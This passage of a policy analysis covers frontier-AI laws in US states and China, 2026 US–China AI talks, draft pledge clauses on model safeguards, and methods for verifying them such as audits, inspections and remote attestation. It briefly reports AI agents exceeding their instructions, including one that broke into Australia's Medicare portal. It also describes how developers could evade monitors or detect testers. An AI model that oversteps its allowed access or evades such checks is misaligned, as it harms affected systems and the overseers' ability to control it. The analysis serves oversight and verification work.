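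New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with some stronger terms. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York will require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three federal proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

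| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published frameworks that cover weight security and internal use; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
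| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Federal bill | Commerce Department regulator, model evaluations and power to block dangerous models, as in the other two federal proposals |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Federal bill | Government approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

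The penalties under the state laws are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company these duties cover. A developer that already wants good safeguards will probably comply anyway, partly for its reputation. An enforceable duty matters most when a developer has decided a safeguard costs too much, and the fine would do little to change that decision.

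U.S. states also cannot make international commitments for the United States. If the federal government made a pledge to China and relied on California law to carry it out, California could later amend that law without breaking any promise of its own. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the federal government direct knowledge of what happens inside a developer, but it had only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

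AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is more optimistic about existing powers, arguing that the government could already require companies to pause work on frontier models, including internal ones, with very little preparation. The June order partly supports this because it showed how quickly a company will obey, but it does not show that the government could lawfully order a pause unrelated to foreigners.

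### Chinese rules

China has regulated public access to generative AI since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service to the public. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services. Regulators can also inspect a provider, demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms, and suspend its service.

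The assessment mainly covers what a model tells the public. Under the tests in a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The committee therefore put numbers on both "always" and "never", as Carl Walske did for warheads in 1968, though its limits are far looser and address a very different danger.

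The Interim Measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the measures do not cover internal models or agents, however capable. It is less clear whether publishing model weights for download counts as offering a service.

Other Chinese rules apply to companies' internal operations, but they are general rules on computer networks. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to protect their systems, keep logs for at least six months and help the police and state security services. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fines and added an article on AI that calls for stronger risk monitoring. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, compared with 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The Chinese rules cover incidents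 such as attacks and system failures, so they would probably cover a serious theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt.

China has mostly relied on guidance to address frontier risks. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI systems and recommends keeping important decisions in human hands, but it carries no penalties. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments that covered infrastructure security and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). An industry alliance organized the commitments under a research academy that belongs to the industry ministry, so they may be less voluntary than similar commitments by companies in California.

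The Chinese government could probably restrict the publication of weights. China's Export Control Law allows it to impose temporary controls on an unlisted item for up to two years, much as the American law allows interim controls. In 2020 China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave the government a say over any sale of TikTok's American business. But the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were available to download in December 2026, so the government was not then blocking foreign access to China's strongest open model.

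The Chinese government also has informal influence over AI developers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. A private company in China has little chance of resisting such a request in court, which gives Beijing more power over its developers than Washington has over its own. But informal instructions are harder for outsiders to observe than published laws, and a government can drop them without outsiders knowing.

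### A regulator compared with a commander

A military can check its own weapons without a warrant or a statute. An American officer who refuses a lawful order to lock a weapon can lose command the same day and face a court-martial. Nuclear weapons have no private customers who could sue to have them unlocked. The government also employs the designers and keeps the codes, so it knows what its safeguards are.

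The Commerce Department had none of these advantages in June 2026. Anthropic kept the models, ran the safeguards and knew more about the flaw than the officials who wrote the letter. Kessler told Congress that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for the technical assessment. The center depends heavily on companies letting it test their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to share early versions, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A government that relies on such agreements may not know that a company has a dangerous model until the company chooses to disclose it.

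Government ownership of a weapon does not guarantee that its safeguards work, as the Minuteman codes showed. But when the US government finally decided to change those codes, it needed only its own officers to do it. To get an equivalent change from every frontier AI developer, the US government would need a new statute or the companies' cooperation, and the Chinese government would need at least an instruction that its companies followed without being monitored.

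Each government has something close to a commander's authority over the copies of models that its armed forces and intelligence agencies run on their own computers. It can limit access to them, require two people to approve an action, and dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. These copies are the closest AI equivalent of the nuclear weapons "under its control" in the 1971 US-Soviet agreement, although the developer that supplied a model may still hold other copies.

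## What might a US–Chinese pledge on AI safeguards say?

Neither the United States nor China has promised the other that it will safeguard its own AI models. Between November 2024 and early December 2026, their leaders agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials also describe an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. A pledge would have to build on these agreements, which contain very little detail, and on what each government wants.

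### The record from 2024 to 2026

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement defines no terms and includes no means of follow-up. It rules out a machine that launches on its own, but not an AI system that advises the person deciding. If a president ordered a launch in response to a false warning from an AI system, a human would still have made the decision.

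Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump said they had talked about possibly working together on AI guardrails. Asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026).

The second meeting, in Washington in September, had more definite results. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what one side would have to tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed both agreements. The two governments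 also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Associated Press, 2026, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*).

According to the White House, both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's account kept to "artificial intelligence". The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but a pledge would need to define the systems it covers. A pledge to safeguard all "AI" would cover spam filters, while one limited to superintelligence, on researchers' usual definition, might not cover any existing model.

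Shortly before the September summit, officials held the first round of talks under Trump (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Biden's officials had met Chinese counterparts on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). This was a plan rather than an agreement, and it mainly concerned testing, which does not by itself protect a model's weights from theft.

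Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as covering "major military actions", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under the narrower description, an AI system could still choose and strike a single vehicle on its own.

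The word "involved" is also weak. An officer who approves 500 targets chosen by AI during an eight-hour shift is involved in every decision, but has less than a minute for each. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military AI. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), reported for Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. They presented this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. Xinhua's English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that the leaders did agree to draw up an action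 plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Such accounts are selective, so Xi may well have accepted the point about military decisions. But Washington would find it hard to hold Beijing to a promise that only American officials have described.

The evidence for "minimum guardrails", another reported result of the meeting, is weaker still. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an article from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they "didn't get into the definition". Neither Xinhua's accounts nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview uses the phrase. The aggregator also converts its dollar figures into yen, so Trump's words may have been translated into Japanese and back. Even if the quotation is accurate, it does not commit either country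 to anything.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, and did not mention an AI pledge.

The 2026 agreements resemble the Hot Line and the notification duties in the 1971 agreement, but they include no counterpart to Article 1, the promise to maintain safeguards. Washington and Moscow also began with communication, setting up the Hot Line in 1963, eight years before they made that promise.

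### What each government wants

The Trump administration wants to keep the American lead in AI. Bessent said in November that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. In May he had said that there would probably be no talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted the United States to set best practices and then "roll those out to the world". A reciprocal pledge fits this approach poorly, because both sides would make the same promise as equals.

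Trump's position has shifted. Hours before the September talks, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he has also said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. By 9 November he was more open to guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later he reportedly endorsed minimum guardrails, but the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation. He probably wouldn't sign much more than a promise that leaves every decision to the American government, and he might change his mind before one was drafted.

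At the September talks, Xi did not support Trump's claim that China opposed guardrails. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The Chinese account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"; 李 and 颜, 2026), reported that Xi called for human control of AI and joint efforts to prevent its misuse. He also said that each country should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other.

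Xi's remark about guarding against each other probably refers partly to American limits on advanced chips, to which Beijing has long objected. The Commerce Department tightened those limits on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China might ask Washington to loosen them in return for signing a pledge. Washington is unlikely to agree, because it sees the limits as protecting its lead. The dispute remained open after Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Beijing could also refuse to promise that Chinese companies will meet a security standard while Washington limits the hardware they can buy to meet it.

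Several analysts favor starting small. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a 6 October discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side. His examples were exchanges on how to test for loss of control and how to build test environments that actually contain a model. China Daily is a state newspaper and the Chinese government wants the dialogue, but the article also reported the main objection.

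That objection came from James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China. He said arms control was not the right framework at this stage, arguing that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiators need. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

Lewis's objection is strong against a common security standard, because the two governments could hardly set one without knowing something about each other's models. It matters less for a clause like Article 1, under which each government judges only its own safeguards and needs no data from its rival. Their different views of the risks would still affect such a clause, since a government that sees little danger will deem few safeguards necessary.

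### Three draft clauses

The simplest clause keeps the 1971 wording and replaces nuclear weapons with frontier models:

> Each Party will maintain and improve, as it deems necessary, its existing organizational and technical arrangements for preventing the accidental or unauthorized use of frontier models under its control.

The phrase "under its control" would probably limit this clause to copies of models that a government runs itself. The clause would then cover none of the accidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The drafters could write "under its jurisdiction" instead, but each government would then be making a promise about how private companies behave.

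International law has a due diligence standard for promises of that kind. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on a shared river, the International Court of Justice held that this standard requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly on private operators. A state making such a pledge would not be guaranteeing that no company's safeguards ever fail.

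Jurisdiction can also overlap. The November chip rules extended to foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. If a Chinese company kept a model's weights in a Malaysian data center, both China and Malaysia would have some claim to regulate the model. A clause covering only models on a party's territory would miss it, so the text should also cover models that a party's companies hold abroad.

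The word "use" is another difficulty. OpenAI intended to use the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so its use was not accidental, although the break-in was unintended. A lawyer could therefore argue that the 1971 wording does not cover agents that exceed their instructions, even though such cases are the most common serious accidents so far.

A stricter clause would set a minimum standard for models that each side names:

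> Each Party will list its most capable models, including unreleased ones, in an annex, and will require anyone who holds a listed model:
> (a) to protect its weights against theft by criminals and by the holder's own staff, and to have two people approve every new copy;
> (b) to log how the holder's staff use the model; and
> (c) to restrict agents that run on the model to the systems their tasks require, and to keep the ability to stop them.
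> Paragraph (a) no longer applies to a model once its developer publishes the weights.

Paragraph (a) corresponds roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale. Both governments have an interest in keeping advanced models away from criminal groups, which might use them against targets in either country. They don't share this interest at SL4 and SL5, where the attackers are states. Washington would like its own developers to reach those levels, but it would not want to help Chinese developers keep out American intelligence, and Beijing has the same preference in reverse. The clause sets a minimum, so either side could do more.

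The annex of named models is the weakest part. Listing unreleased models would show the rival how far ahead or behind a country is, which both governments treat as a secret, but omitting them would leave out the models with the fewest restrictions. The United States and the Soviet Union did not exchange agreed figures on their missiles until the SALT II treaty of 1979, ten years after their negotiations began, and missiles changed far more slowly than AI models do. A list of models would quickly go out of date. Anthropic tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 in the summer, and by December Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model.

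The drafters could replace the names with a rule, such as the threshold of 10^26 training calculations in California's law. The rule would cover new models, but each government would decide which of its own models crossed the threshold, and a rival could not easily check. It would also miss dangerous models trained with less computation, such as one distilled from a stronger model.

The third clause gives up the common standard and adds a regular exchange of information:

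> Each Party will take the measures it considers necessary to prevent the theft, unauthorized use or unintended harmful action of frontier models held under its jurisdiction or by its companies abroad. Every six months it will give the other a written description of those measures and any changes to them. It will notify the other within 72 hours of learning that such a model has entered a computer system in the other's territory without permission, or that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights. Neither Party has to disclose details that would help anyone defeat a safeguard.

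The first sentence corrects the problems with "control" and "use" but keeps the self-judging clause. The written descriptions would partly fill a gap in the 1971 agreement, which gave neither government a right to hear the other's reasons. A government that repeated the same description every six months would give its rival at least some evidence of how seriously it took the promise.

The duty to notify depends on where the harm happens, so the two governments would not have to agree on how severe an incident was. A duty based on severity would probably rely on the companies' own ratings, which differ. But under a duty based on location, a country would not have to notify the other if its model did serious damage only at home. This would be acceptable in a pledge meant mainly to protect each country from the other's accidents.

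The 72 hours, the time limit in New York's law, would start when the government learned of the incident. A government could then avoid having to report accidents by never asking its companies about them. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and no law required it to tell Washington any sooner. The 72 hours should therefore start when the developer learns of the incident, and both governments would need domestic rules that make developers report. China might find this easier than the United States would, because it has a four-hour reporting rule for network operators.

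### The four cases

The table applies each clause, as drafted, to theft of weights, insider misuse, agents that exceed their instructions and published weights.

| Case | 1971 wording | Minimum standard for listed models | Regular exchange of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Doubtful, since the clause concerns use | Requires protection against criminals and staff | Requires protection as each side sees fit, and notice of thefts |
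| Insider misuse | Applies to the government's own copies | Limits copying and requires a log | Requires a description of the rules |
| Agent exceeds its instructions | Doubtful, since the developer intended the use | Restricts access and requires a way to stop the agent | Requires notice if the agent enters a system in the other country |
| Published weights | Does not apply | Requires protection only until publication | No notice; descriptions might mention tests before release |

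The minimum standard is strongest against theft. Because Chinese companies publish their best-known models, China would gain more from better American security than the United States would gain from better Chinese security, at least in keeping advanced models away from criminals.

A duty to report thefts would work badly if the victim suspected the other government. American officials who thought that Chinese intelligence had copied a model's weights would not want to tell Beijing, because that could help the thieves cover their tracks. They would struggle to justify silence under the exception for details that help to defeat a safeguard, since the clause requires notice of the theft itself. The drafters would need to either exempt such cases or accept that both governments would quietly ignore the duty. An exemption would be more honest, and the duty would still cover theft by criminals.

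All three drafts are weak against misuse by insiders with enough authority. Two-person approval and logs can catch an engineer who copies weights or runs a model for private ends, if somebody reads the logs. They do much less to stop a chief executive. Like Article 1, the drafts also don't cover authorized use, so a government could use its own model for purposes its rival finds alarming without breaking any clause.

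For agents, the minimum standard reduces the number of accidents, and exchanging information helps the other country respond to those that still happen. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's records. The September agreement provides a channel for telling Beijing, but published accounts mention no duty for Washington to use it. Without a message, Chinese investigators would find an intrusion from American computers and might reasonably suspect American intelligence. The case for a duty to notify is strong here because Washington can truthfully explain that nobody ordered the attack.

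Beijing might not believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent. A habit of reporting small incidents would make a later message about a serious one easier to believe. Starting with incidents that are already public, as Chan proposes, would help build that habit with little risk.

None of the drafts restricts publishing model weights, because China would be unlikely to accept that and Washington might not either. The two governments could instead promise separately that developers will test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing before release is the closest thing to a starting point for that promise. The two sides would still have to agree on which test results should stop a release.

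### Two parties or more

The strongest argument for limiting a pledge to the United States and China is that their companies build the most capable models, and each extra party would make the text harder to agree on. The United States also opposes global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. Two months earlier, China had proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. Trying to turn a bilateral pledge into a global one would reopen that dispute.

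But accidents can involve other countries, as the Medicare breach and the British institute's hacking tests showed. A pledge between only the United States and China would give Australia no right to be told about the next break-in and would place no duty on Britain.

The two governments could deal with the first problem by promising to notify any country when one of their companies' models enters that country's systems without permission. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two states can give rights to a third that has not signed their agreement. Australia could then demand a prompt warning without taking part in the negotiations.

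France in 1976 and Britain in 1977 each signed an agreement with the Soviet Union on preventing accidental nuclear war, which included similar promises about safeguards. Neither had to join the American agreement or negotiate with Washington over its terms. Both countries have developers or institutes that handle advanced AI models, and they could make similar agreements on AI with China.

Russia could also join, because the leaders of the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals have already begun to negotiate together. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint statement, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be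 fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. The statement contained no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks.

The trilateral statement shows that the three leaders can agree on a single text. They did so by repeating a principle that their governments had already endorsed in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Washington and Beijing have not yet published a joint text on AI. Russia has strong hacking capabilities but no leading AI developer, so if it joined an AI pledge, it would have little of its own to safeguard and much to learn from the others' descriptions of their safeguards.

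Political disputes could also end an AI dialogue before it produced a pledge. China and the United States last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen. A pledge that each side carries out within its own borders could survive a break in relations better than a schedule of meetings, but the exchange of information every six months would probably stop first.

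## How could an AI pledge be checked?

Washington and Moscow did not need checks on Article 1 because each government had its own reasons to guard its weapons. The United States and China have similar reasons to want their developers to guard frontier models, so a pledge about safeguards that are easy to adopt might also hold without checks. Checks matter more for safeguards that burden a developer more than they benefit it, such as keeping model weights in a few isolated rooms, which slows research.

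Most research on checking AI agreements concerns a different kind of promise, such as a limit on the size of models anyone may train. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent ways to check rules on models, data and code. They did not cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies, though they think some of the methods could help there. In one respect safeguards are easier to check than limits, because a government can show that it has a safeguard more easily than it can prove that it has not trained a forbidden model. But a safeguard may be only a software setting, which is much harder to see from outside than a large data center.

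*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early survey, groups methods by how much they require of the suspected country. Some need no access to the country, some need its permission to enter, and some need rules about its hardware. Methods that need less access reveal less, but the two governments could agree on them sooner.

### Checks that need no entry

The simplest check is to read what developers publish. California law already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover weight security and internal use, so Chinese officials can read them without asking anyone. Publishing reveals little sensitive information, because the company chooses what to include. The frameworks describe what a company has promised to do, but the company may follow them badly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone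 can't justify confidence in frontier developers, partly because many important details are rightly confidential. American officials would also learn less than Chinese officials, because Chinese developers publish much less about how they protect unreleased models.

In an official declaration, a government describes its country's safeguards and takes responsibility for the description. It can only declare what it knows. In 2024 American developers had to tell their government how they protected model weights during training, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggested making those protections stricter over time. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement in January 2025. A declaration can be false because the government lied or because a company misled it, and a rival would struggle to tell which. A declaration also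 reveals the general shape of a country's defenses, and its omissions may point to gaps. Still, it gives the other side something definite to compare with later evidence, and a false declaration is a clearer breach of good faith than a weak safeguard.

Each government's own testers could also share results with the other side, showing what a model can do and how well its filters block dangerous requests. A government could mislead its rival by choosing easy tests or leaving out unreleased models. Some of this testing needs no cooperation, since anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it. But as Baker and colleagues point out, tests of public products miss internal uses, and a dishonest developer might recognize the testers from their questions or network addresses and treat them differently. Tests of a model's answers also don't show who can copy its weights.

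Employees know more than outsiders and could report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs among the methods countries could use soonest, because they need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each person who knew of a violation had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 76% with 287 people. It would be about 10% with only the 20 people RAND would allow to copy weights. Restricting access to protect the weights therefore also reduces the number of people who could report a violation.

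Whistleblowers are better at revealing that everyday rules are being neglected. Hundreds of employees know whether copying a file requires a colleague's approval. A government could still defeat a whistleblower program by confining violations to a small, closely watched group or by frightening everyone else. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and the other side's checkers, with rewards for reports and a narrow list of permitted subjects. Under present law, a Chinese engineer who met American officials this way would risk an espionage charge, so both governments would have to promise immunity. The meetings would also give foreign officials regular chances to recruit spies. Interviews with staff pose the same problem, and they are less useful if staff lie well.

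States can gather intelligence without permission, but satellites are of little use for finding a secret copy of a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, the power used by some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 16 such chips, which would draw about 16 kilowatts. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter than any of the pledges considered here, but it would still leave room for a secret copy, because anyone could keep 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total, outside monitored buildings.

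Spies and hackers can learn much more than satellite images show, since someone who breaks into a developer's network finds out how good its safeguards are. Their findings can privately reassure a government that a pledge is being kept. But an intelligence service that finds a gap in the safeguards may prefer to exploit it, and a government that complains publicly about the gap reveals that it has been spying.

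### Auditors

An outside auditor sees a company's internal records and reports a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, with rough costs and January 2026 estimates of when each could be ready. The dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | What auditors do | Rough cost | What they could miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for a few weeks, with some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
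| 2 | Spend months reviewing records and interviewing staff | $1 million or more | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Collusion, or tampering with chips or monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Add several independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | New methods of evasion and unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

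Brundage and colleagues call the highest level of assurance "treaty-grade" and think cooperation between the United States and China on basic standards might need it. Auditors at the lower levels can find carelessness, but they largely assume the company is honest. Such audits might be enough for a pledge both governments want to keep, but not if either is tempted to break it.

Auditors usually test a sample of a company's controls, which are specific safeguards such as a rule that two people must approve each copy of the weights. Suppose a developer has 200 controls, 10 of which have failed, and an auditor picks 30 at random. The chance that all 30 work is 190/200 × 189/199 × … × 161/171, or about 0.19, so the auditor has about an 81% chance of finding at least one failure. Testing 51 controls would raise this to 95%.

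If only one control had failed, a sample of 30 would include it just 15% of the time. Random sampling is good at detecting widespread neglect but poor at detecting a single failure. It also works only if the auditor keeps the selection secret, because a developer who knew it in advance could repair those 30 controls and ignore the rest.

A control that passes an audit may still fail against a real attacker. Auditors often check only that a control exists and that staff use it as the rules require. An auditor who confirmed that each Minuteman control center had a code panel would have passed all of them, even if the code was eight zeros. A log might list two employees' names beside every copy of a model's weights, even though one intruder controlled both their computers. Auditors may also test only a random sample of controls, while an attacker can examine all of them and use the weakest,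 or combine several small flaws that an auditor would consider harmless individually.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may relax a filter or give a model new tools after an audit, so that the auditor's findings no longer describe the system in use. They also warn that an auditor may examine a well-protected public product while the company's training computers or weight storage are less secure.

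Auditors can reduce these risks by hiring people to attack the company's systems. A failed attack is better evidence than a completed checklist, but it shows only that one team failed on one budget. A million dollars buys only a few years of one expert's work, while the SL5 task force is planning for attacks by 1,000 experts working for years.

### Neutral inspectors and visits

Each government could let an auditor from a neutral body see the details but share only its conclusions with the rival. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI. Belfield's version would grow out of the network of national AI testing institutes and try out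 data center inspections only in its last phase.

Building such an agency might take years or decades, as Belfield acknowledges, and the Trump administration rejects global bodies for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to a lighter arrangement, the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. The two governments could also jointly hire an auditing firm from a country they both accept.

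Developers could deceive a neutral auditor in the same ways as any other. The auditor would know the weaknesses of both countries' developers, which would make it a prime target for every capable intelligence service. Brundage and colleagues think the highest level of audit might need security-cleared staff from several countries. Probably few people could get clearances from both the United States and China.

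Visits to data centers depend least on new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. To check safeguards, inspectors could look for guards, locked rooms and two people working together where the rules require it. They could also check a limit on outgoing data if the developer had built it into the equipment. An inspector can measure how much data a cable carries without learning anything about the software behind it.

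Scher and Thiergart favor similar limits for a different purpose. They want chips to be able to answer text requests but not to join distant chips in training a model. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. The same slow cables could protect model weights from theft and help show that a data center was not taking part in a large training run.

Inspectors under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles distinguished types of missile by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable test that would reveal a harmful AI system before it caused harm. A limit on outgoing data is easier to check because it applies to the building rather than the model's behavior.

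A developer could fool inspectors with a second cable or a hidden room, or by removing evidence before they arrived. Surprise visits would help against the last of these. The IAEA looks for hidden rooms by inspecting facilities during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers. Visits reveal a building's layout and routines, and some inspectors might be intelligence officers, so host countries would want to escort them, as they do in nuclear arms control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to chips. They concede that this could leak sensitive information, but accept the risk because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction. Governments are less likely to accept it to verify a modest pledge about safeguards.

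### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, a chip reports what software it is running, and someone far away can check the report. The process works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone may see.
2. When the computer starts, the hardware measures its software by calculating a hash, a short number that works like a fingerprint. Changing even one character of the software produces a different hash.
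3. The checker sends a new random number, so that the computer cannot answer with an old report.
4. The chip puts the hash and the random number in a report and signs it with its secret key.
5. The checker uses the public key to confirm the signature, then follows the certificates back to the manufacturer to confirm that the chip is genuine. Finally, the checker compares the hash with that of the approved software.

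For example, American and Chinese engineers might review a program that runs a model, logs every request and never releases the weights. They would record the program's hash. A Chinese official could then confirm that a computer in Virginia had started that exact program, without learning anything about the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of such evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer.

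Nvidia's Blackwell systems can already do much of this across several AI chips. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the main processor and the AI chips each supply a signed report, and the AI chips release the keys for a protected session only after the checks succeed. A developer could likewise give the decryption key for the weights only to computers that pass the checks, so that attestation would help enforce a safeguard as well as prove that it existed.

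Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organization. He thinks they could use the method at scale today. But *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no documentation from Anthropic or OpenAI of this kind of protection for their ordinary services, so outsiders cannot yet request reports produced this way about most use of their models.

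Attestation proves only that approved software started on a particular chip, so it cannot show that no other copy of the model exists. A developer could pass every check on 100,000 chips while keeping a second copy of the weights on a disk. To rule this out, the two governments would have to track every chip that had held the weights since training began. Baker and colleagues think future chips might make something like this possible by encrypting the weights so that only other monitored chips can read them. Even then, the system would miss any copy made before it was in place.

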